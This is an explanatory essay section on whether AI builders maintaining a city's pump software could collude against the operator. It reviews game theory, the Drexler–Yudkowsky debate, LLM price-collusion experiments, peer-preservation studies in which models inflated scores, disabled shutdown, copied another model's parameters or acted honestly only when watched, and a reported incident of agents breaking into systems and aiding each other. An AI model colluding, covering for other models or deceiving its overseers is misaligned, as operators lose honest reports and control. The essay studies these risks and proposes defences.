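Wheeler's dissertation suggests a simple first test. The city could ask its engineers to rebuild the pump software on a clean machine without help from any AI. If they can't, the city has not kept the records it needs to check what it is running. In Wheeler's experience, attempts to rebuild a program exactly from its own source often fail, partly because many organisations do not record everything they need to do so.

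They should also practise making changes. An engineer might spend two days a month repairing a planted fault by hand, or predicting what the schedule will do on a difficult day and comparing the prediction with the result. This would take 24 staff-days a year, a fifth of the 120 assumed for three handovers.

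## Whether AI builders could act together against the operator

The proposal's fourth premise is that builders will not act together against the operator. Rotation depends heavily on this premise, because the operator counts on each builder to expose what the last one left behind. For example, when builder B takes over a city's pumps from builder A, it may find an account that A left open on the server. If B doesn't report the account, the city has paid for a handover and still doesn't know about it.

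### Agreements, tacit coordination and shared habits

Builders could keep the account secret by explicit agreement. A might leave a note in the files, asking its successor to ignore the account and offering the same favour in return. They could also coordinate without exchanging messages. If B expects to hand the pumps back to A in a few months, it might stay silent about A's account in the hope that A will overlook B's own shortcuts. Or both models may have learned in training that such accounts are normal, so neither thinks of mentioning one. That would not be collusion, but the city would be just as badly off.

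The city needs a different defence in each case. To guard against a note from A to B, it can search the files or control which ones B receives. It can weaken tacit coordination by making sure that A and B won't work together again. Neither measure affects a shared habit, which is the same problem as the shared mistakes described earlier. To counter it, the city needs a builder of another lineage or a check that no builder designed.

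### What two builders gain by bargaining as one

Under the Shapley method used earlier, two builders that can each maintain everything would each get 16.7 of the city's 100 units a year, or 33.3 together. If they bargain as one, the city cannot do without them, and their joint share rises to 50, the same as a sole builder would get. The city would then be paying to keep two builders available without bargaining any better than if it had one.

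The builders could do even better by dividing the work. If A let its knowledge of the alarms and the operator screen lapse, and B did the same with the forecast and the schedule, each would become essential for its half. Three parties would then have to agree, and the city's share would fall to 33.3, leaving 66.7 for the builders. The builders could do this without discussing it, and the city might mistake it for sensible specialisation.

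### When a builder would break an agreement

Suppose A and B bargain as one every year and take 25 units each. Either could secretly offer the city slightly better terms, win all the work, and keep nearly the whole 50 for one year. From then on the two would compete on price, and neither would earn more than its costs. Let the discount factor, δ, be the value a builder puts on a unit next year compared with a unit now. Keeping the agreement is worth

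25 + 25δ + 25δ² + … = 25/(1 − δ)

and breaking it is worth 50. The agreement therefore holds if 25/(1 − δ) is at least 50, which means that δ must be at least one half.

The discount factor also has to account for the chance that the city will not be choosing between the same two builders next year. A builder that values next year's units at 90% of this year's will keep the agreement if it is sure that the city will be. If it thinks the chance is only 50%, its discount factor falls to 45%, and it does better by cheating.

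Rotating builders out on a known date weakens their agreement further. If both builders know that 2030 is their last year, neither has a reason to keep the agreement that year. Since both can foresee this, neither has a reason to keep it in 2029 either, and so on back to the first year. Real parties don't always think so far ahead, but a known end still makes an agreement harder to sustain. The city might let good builders come back, to keep them well behaved in their last months, but the prospect of working together again also gives them a reason to keep their agreement.

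Builders that share a goal may not face this problem. The calculation assumes that A would rather have 50 units for itself than 25 for each of them. If both care only about the total, cheating gains them nothing, because it brings the pair 50 units once instead of 50 every year. Copies of one model could be in this position. A copy might also expect the other to reach the same conclusion it does, and so not expect to cheat alone.

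i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR documented cases in which AI agents gave up their own chance of completing a task to benefit the group.

### Drexler's case that collusion is avoidable

Drexler, who proposed using many bounded AI services instead of a single agent, has made the most detailed argument that an operator can prevent collusion. It first appeared in *Reframing Superintelligence*, and Drexler restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). The argument covers systems that answer questions, including ones far more capable than people. It relies on six conditions that make collusion difficult, all of which a designer can choose.

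1. **Many systems would have to take part.** Four builders are harder to bring together than two.

2. **A single honest system can spoil the plan.** If C reports the account that A and B kept quiet about, their silence has achieved nothing.

3. **The systems differ in history, aims and role.** A reviewer whose task is to find faults in A's work has a task that conflicts with any wish to protect A.

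4. **They can hardly communicate.** The city decides which files pass from one builder to another.

5. **Each makes one decision and cannot observe the others'.** A builder that never returns, and never learns what the others did, can neither reward nor punish them.

6. **They know little about the situation they share.** A reviewer that doesn't know who wrote the code, or what will happen to its author, has little on which to base a deal.

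Drexler adds that good designers would want most of these conditions anyway, because competing proposals give better answers, varied critics catch more errors, and limiting connections between a system's parts reduces unwanted dependencies.

The pump figures support the first two conditions. Suppose four builders can each maintain everything. If all four bargain as one, they get 50 units, or 12.5 each. If one stays out while the other three bargain together, the city in effect has two substitutes, and the outsider gets 16.7. Each builder would therefore prefer to be the outsider, and one departure raises the city's share from 50 to 66.7. With only two builders, each gets 25 inside the agreement and 16.7 outside it, so neither wants to leave. With three, each gets 16.7 either way.

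Rotation meets Drexler's other conditions less well. Each builder reads a great deal of code and notes from its predecessor and leaves more for its successor, so the city cannot stop builders from communicating without stopping the handover. Builders can also see in the code what the others did, and some will return next year. Drexler describes systems that answer a question and are then finished, so his conditions suit a builder that maintains the pumps for months less well than a reviewer that reads a copy of the software once and reports on it.

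### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, answered Drexler in an online discussion. He considers it arrogant to think that people could stop twenty systems much more intelligent than themselves from cooperating if all twenty would benefit. Even without exchanging messages, each system could estimate how the others were likely to reason, and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same.

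AI builders would not need similar goals to act together against the operator. Unless their goals are exact opposites, some outcomes are better for all of them than fighting each other. Yudkowsky thinks they would leave people out of the bargain, because people could not predict such systems well enough to be useful partners. Another participant doubted this, since AI systems with unrelated goals have no more reason to side with each other than with people, and a few that were partly on people's side could form a coalition with people.

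Drexler replied that Yudkowsky's point did not bear on the proposal. Drexler was attacking the view that collusion would defeat every possible arrangement of several AI systems. A single arrangement that resists collusion would refute that view, however many others fail. Drexler thought that people who dismiss so many promising designs should have something close to a theorem.

Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof and accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate. That left the question of how anyone could use weak systems to prevent disaster when stronger ones arrived soon afterwards. Drexler answered that systems with limited jobs could still be excellent at engineering, planning and simulated attacks, and so could help people build defences in advance.

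Yudkowsky also objected to making AI systems watch each other because they would have to think about other minds and about deception. He would rather build one system that thinks only about its technical task, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds at all. The operator faces a small version of this choice with the pump builders, since a builder that is good at finding hidden functions presumably also knows how to hide one.

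Others in the discussion pointed out to Drexler that copies of the same model may have no reason to betray each other. Drexler agreed that copies might support one another's deceptions and advised counting them as a single source of information where that matters. An operator can also restart a copy from a saved state and question it repeatedly in different ways, which makes a false story harder to maintain.

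One participant found Drexler's argument convincing, but only for large groups of carefully designed systems. With two systems and few restrictions, the participant expected collusion to become almost certain as their capabilities grew. The pump figures support this view, since a builder gains by leaving an agreement when there are four builders but not when there are two.

The same participant favoured jobs in which a system's cleverness affects how good the result is but not whether it is correct. The city could arrange this by running a simple program to reject any schedule that breaks the tank rule or runs the two forbidden pumps together. Colluding builders could then waste electricity but not drain the tanks, as long as the city had written the rules correctly and no builder could change the program.

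Drexler seems right that collusion is not inevitable in every design. But a city needs to know whether its own arrangement prevents collusion. If it has two builders that take turns and read each other's notes, knowing that some design would prevent collusion doesn't help much. Yudkowsky's argument is about systems that are generally far more capable than people, so it gives little idea of how the builders now on sale behave, though there are experiments on that question.

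### Language models that raise prices together

Economists have tested tacit coordination by letting language models set prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents run competing firms for 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and was told to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion, and the agents could communicate only through the prices they set.

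The researchers ran 21 sessions with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. When the prompt only repeated the aim of long-run profit, the two firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist would. Prices were lower when the prompt pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Neither wording looks like an instruction to collude or to compete, so an operator could change how the firms set prices without meaning to.

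The agents acted much as the calculation about broken agreements would predict. On average they answered a price cut with several periods of lower prices, and in some of their written plans they warned against price wars. To test whether the plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an early point in a session, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent set the next price. It chose a substantially higher price than it had without the change. The main results also held in February 2026 with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

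A city that wants to use different vendors' models needs to know whether mixing them prevents them from acting together. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in a market and gave them the cheapest models from four vendors. The study tested 11 combinations, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. In the table, 0% means that the sellers earned the competitive profit and 100% means that they earned as much as a monopolist. The last column shows the average for markets in which all four sellers used the same model from the combination.

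| Models used by the four sellers | Share of the possible gain from collusion | Average of the single-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | |
| Four Gemini | 72% | |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | |
| Four GPT | −15% | |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 29% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 32% |
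| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 4% |
| One of each | 2% | 40% |

The figure for GPT is negative because its sellers' prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost customers. It does not mean that the sellers competed hard.

Mixing two vendors' models sometimes made outcomes worse for customers. Gemini and Claude together came closer to the monopoly profit than either did in a single-model market, and DeepSeek's prices rose when it was paired with Gemini. The market with all four models was best for customers, but three of its 20 runs still ended close to the monopoly profit. On Lee's main statistical test, none of the differences between mixed and single-model markets is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the general pattern deserves more weight than any single comparison. That pattern gives some support to the view that several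 varied systems are safer than two.

In an experiment that Lee describes, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) likewise found that pairs of models from different vendors colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. In the simulated market on which the experiment was based, two AI firms sold the same two products, and each withdrew from the one the other could make more cheaply, without communicating. Two pump builders could come to divide their work as described above in much the same way.

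Lee's results also include a clear case of shared habit. Every Gemini seller in every run opened with a price of exactly 3.00, although the monopoly price was 2.05. In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini, all four copies stayed at 3.00, which hurt customers and left each seller with less than half of the competitive profit. In their notes, the sellers called this a stable cooperative equilibrium.

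Fear of punishment doesn't fully explain the high prices in the other runs either. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. Some of this behaviour might therefore continue even if a city made punishment impossible by never letting the same builders meet twice.

These agents were all told to maximise a seller's profit, whereas an AI builder is told to look after the operator's software. The experiments therefore bear most directly on vendors, which may let models write their bids for the city's work. The city could then pay too much even though nobody had discussed prices, as with suppliers that bid for half an order. The experiments also show that models can coordinate without messages when this helps them follow their instructions, but not that a builder would coordinate against the city.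 Asking the builder will not settle the question, because GPT-4 in ChatGPT told Fish and colleagues that it would not lead a seller into collusion, although it did so in their experiments.

### Models that protect other models

Research on whether models protect one another is closer to the builders' situation. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave a model an ordinary task that, if done honestly, would lead to another model being shut down. In one scenario, it had to score the other model's answers, which were bad enough to fail. In another, it had to move files off a server before the server closed, but a rule excluded the file containing the other model's parameters from the move.

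All eight models in the study sometimes protected another model. They inflated its scores, switched off the shutdown mechanism, copied its parameters to another machine, or behaved honestly only when they thought somebody was watching. The rates reached 99% in some conditions. Models protected the other model more often if records showed that it had been a good collaborator, but they also protected uncooperative ones. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting the other model.

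This resembles a handover quite closely. The city asks B to judge A's work, and B may be able to infer that a bad report will end A's contract. If B raises A's score or leaves out a fault, the city loses the benefit of a second opinion. B can do this without an agreement with A or any hope of a return favour, so the repeated-game condition does not apply.

A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), tested five of the models and confirmed that they favoured good collaborators. The exact rates are less certain. The replication's rates were within 10 percentage points of the original's for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but differed by more than 20 points for Gemini 3 Flash. When the original researchers reran Gemini with the same set-up, their own figures changed too, possibly because Google had altered the model.

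The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the human got about as much protection as the AI. A later Fortune (2026) article quotes the original researchers as suggesting either a general aversion to harming others or "something resembling AI solidarity". The similar protection for humans favours the first explanation. That is less worrying than AI solidarity, but it does not help a city that wants an honest report. If so, a city might get a franker review if no human or AI stood to lose from it.

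More capable models were not always more protective, so these results don't support a simple rule that collusion grows with capability. Among five sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5, the larger ones generally protected others less. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective and GPT-5.2 less so. However, none of these models is anything like the systems Yudkowsky had in mind.

### Whether protection crosses vendors

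If models protected only models from the same vendor, the city could solve the problem by hiring a reviewer from another vendor. Some known cases do involve models from the same vendor. Cierra's *When AI Models Form Alliances*, a company blog post, quotes Gemini 3 refusing to delete a model it called "Gemini Agent 2".

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models from different vendors acted with consideration for other models in seven settings. One setting tested whether a model supported a subordinate agent that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most considerate overall. Both it and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate towards their own model family than towards others.

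A reviewer from another vendor should therefore help somewhat, at least with those two models. But this study measured consideration, which might only be harmless courtesy, and not whether a reviewer would lie to its operator. A model that will distort a report to save a human employee's job might well do the same for another vendor's model, so changing vendors may not fully solve the problem.

### Agents at work on the same system

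In 2026, agents inside OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Peer preservation in LLMs*, they had set up an unauthorised message board and took unauthorised actions to help one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that agents used attack methods that others had posted, and that there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group.

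Drexler's second condition relies on somebody speaking up, and here apparently nobody did. But the agents all belonged to one company and could communicate freely, which are two of the conditions under which Drexler expects collusion. The incident is therefore weak evidence about builders from four vendors that never work at the same time. Cassel and colleagues also note that nobody knows whether concern for other agents' welfare played any part.

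Copies of a model do not always cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave three Claude agents incompatible instructions for the same software project, without telling them about each other. The agents took the unexplained changes for deliberate obstruction and escalated until they disabled one another's accounts. In other experiments, Anthropic did find collusion among Claude agents. It also reports that current agents work well with another agent when they can treat it as a tool, but badly when they must treat it as an equal with its own aims.

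Two builders running the same model therefore don't necessarily share a purpose, because their instructions matter too. The city can give builders opposed tasks, as Drexler advises, but it should do so on copies of the software, because two builders working against each other on the live pumps could do more damage than two that collude.

### Finding out whether a reviewer holds back

The city could measure part of this danger by planting one fault in each of 100 copies of the software and giving them to B to review. For 50 copies, chosen at random, the city would also tell B that it will dismiss the author if the work is bad. If B reports 45 of the 50 faults without that warning but only 30 of the 50 with it, the city has learned that B shields other builders, and roughly how much. B might recognise the exercise as a test and behave better than usual, so a good result is weaker evidence than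 a bad one.

In real reviews, the city should then leave out who wrote the code and what depends on the report. This requires nothing extra and removes the information that prompted the protective behaviour in the experiments. B could still guess these things, but it would have no record of working with A, and such records made that behaviour more common when the relationship had been good.

Competition authorities also offer leniency to the first member of a cartel that confesses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) lists this among the human practices that might carry over to AI, alongside penalties, audits and changes to market design. The city could promise extra work to any builder that exposes something its predecessor hid. It would have to verify each report, since a builder that wanted the work could invent a hidden function or plant one itself. The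 promise would only attract a builder or vendor that wants more work.

Penalties are harder to carry over to AI agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* points out that coordination can be hard to trace to particular agents, and that agents are easy to copy or modify. If the city bans A for hiding an account, a slightly altered A may bid for the next turn under another brand, unless the ban covers every builder with the same base model.
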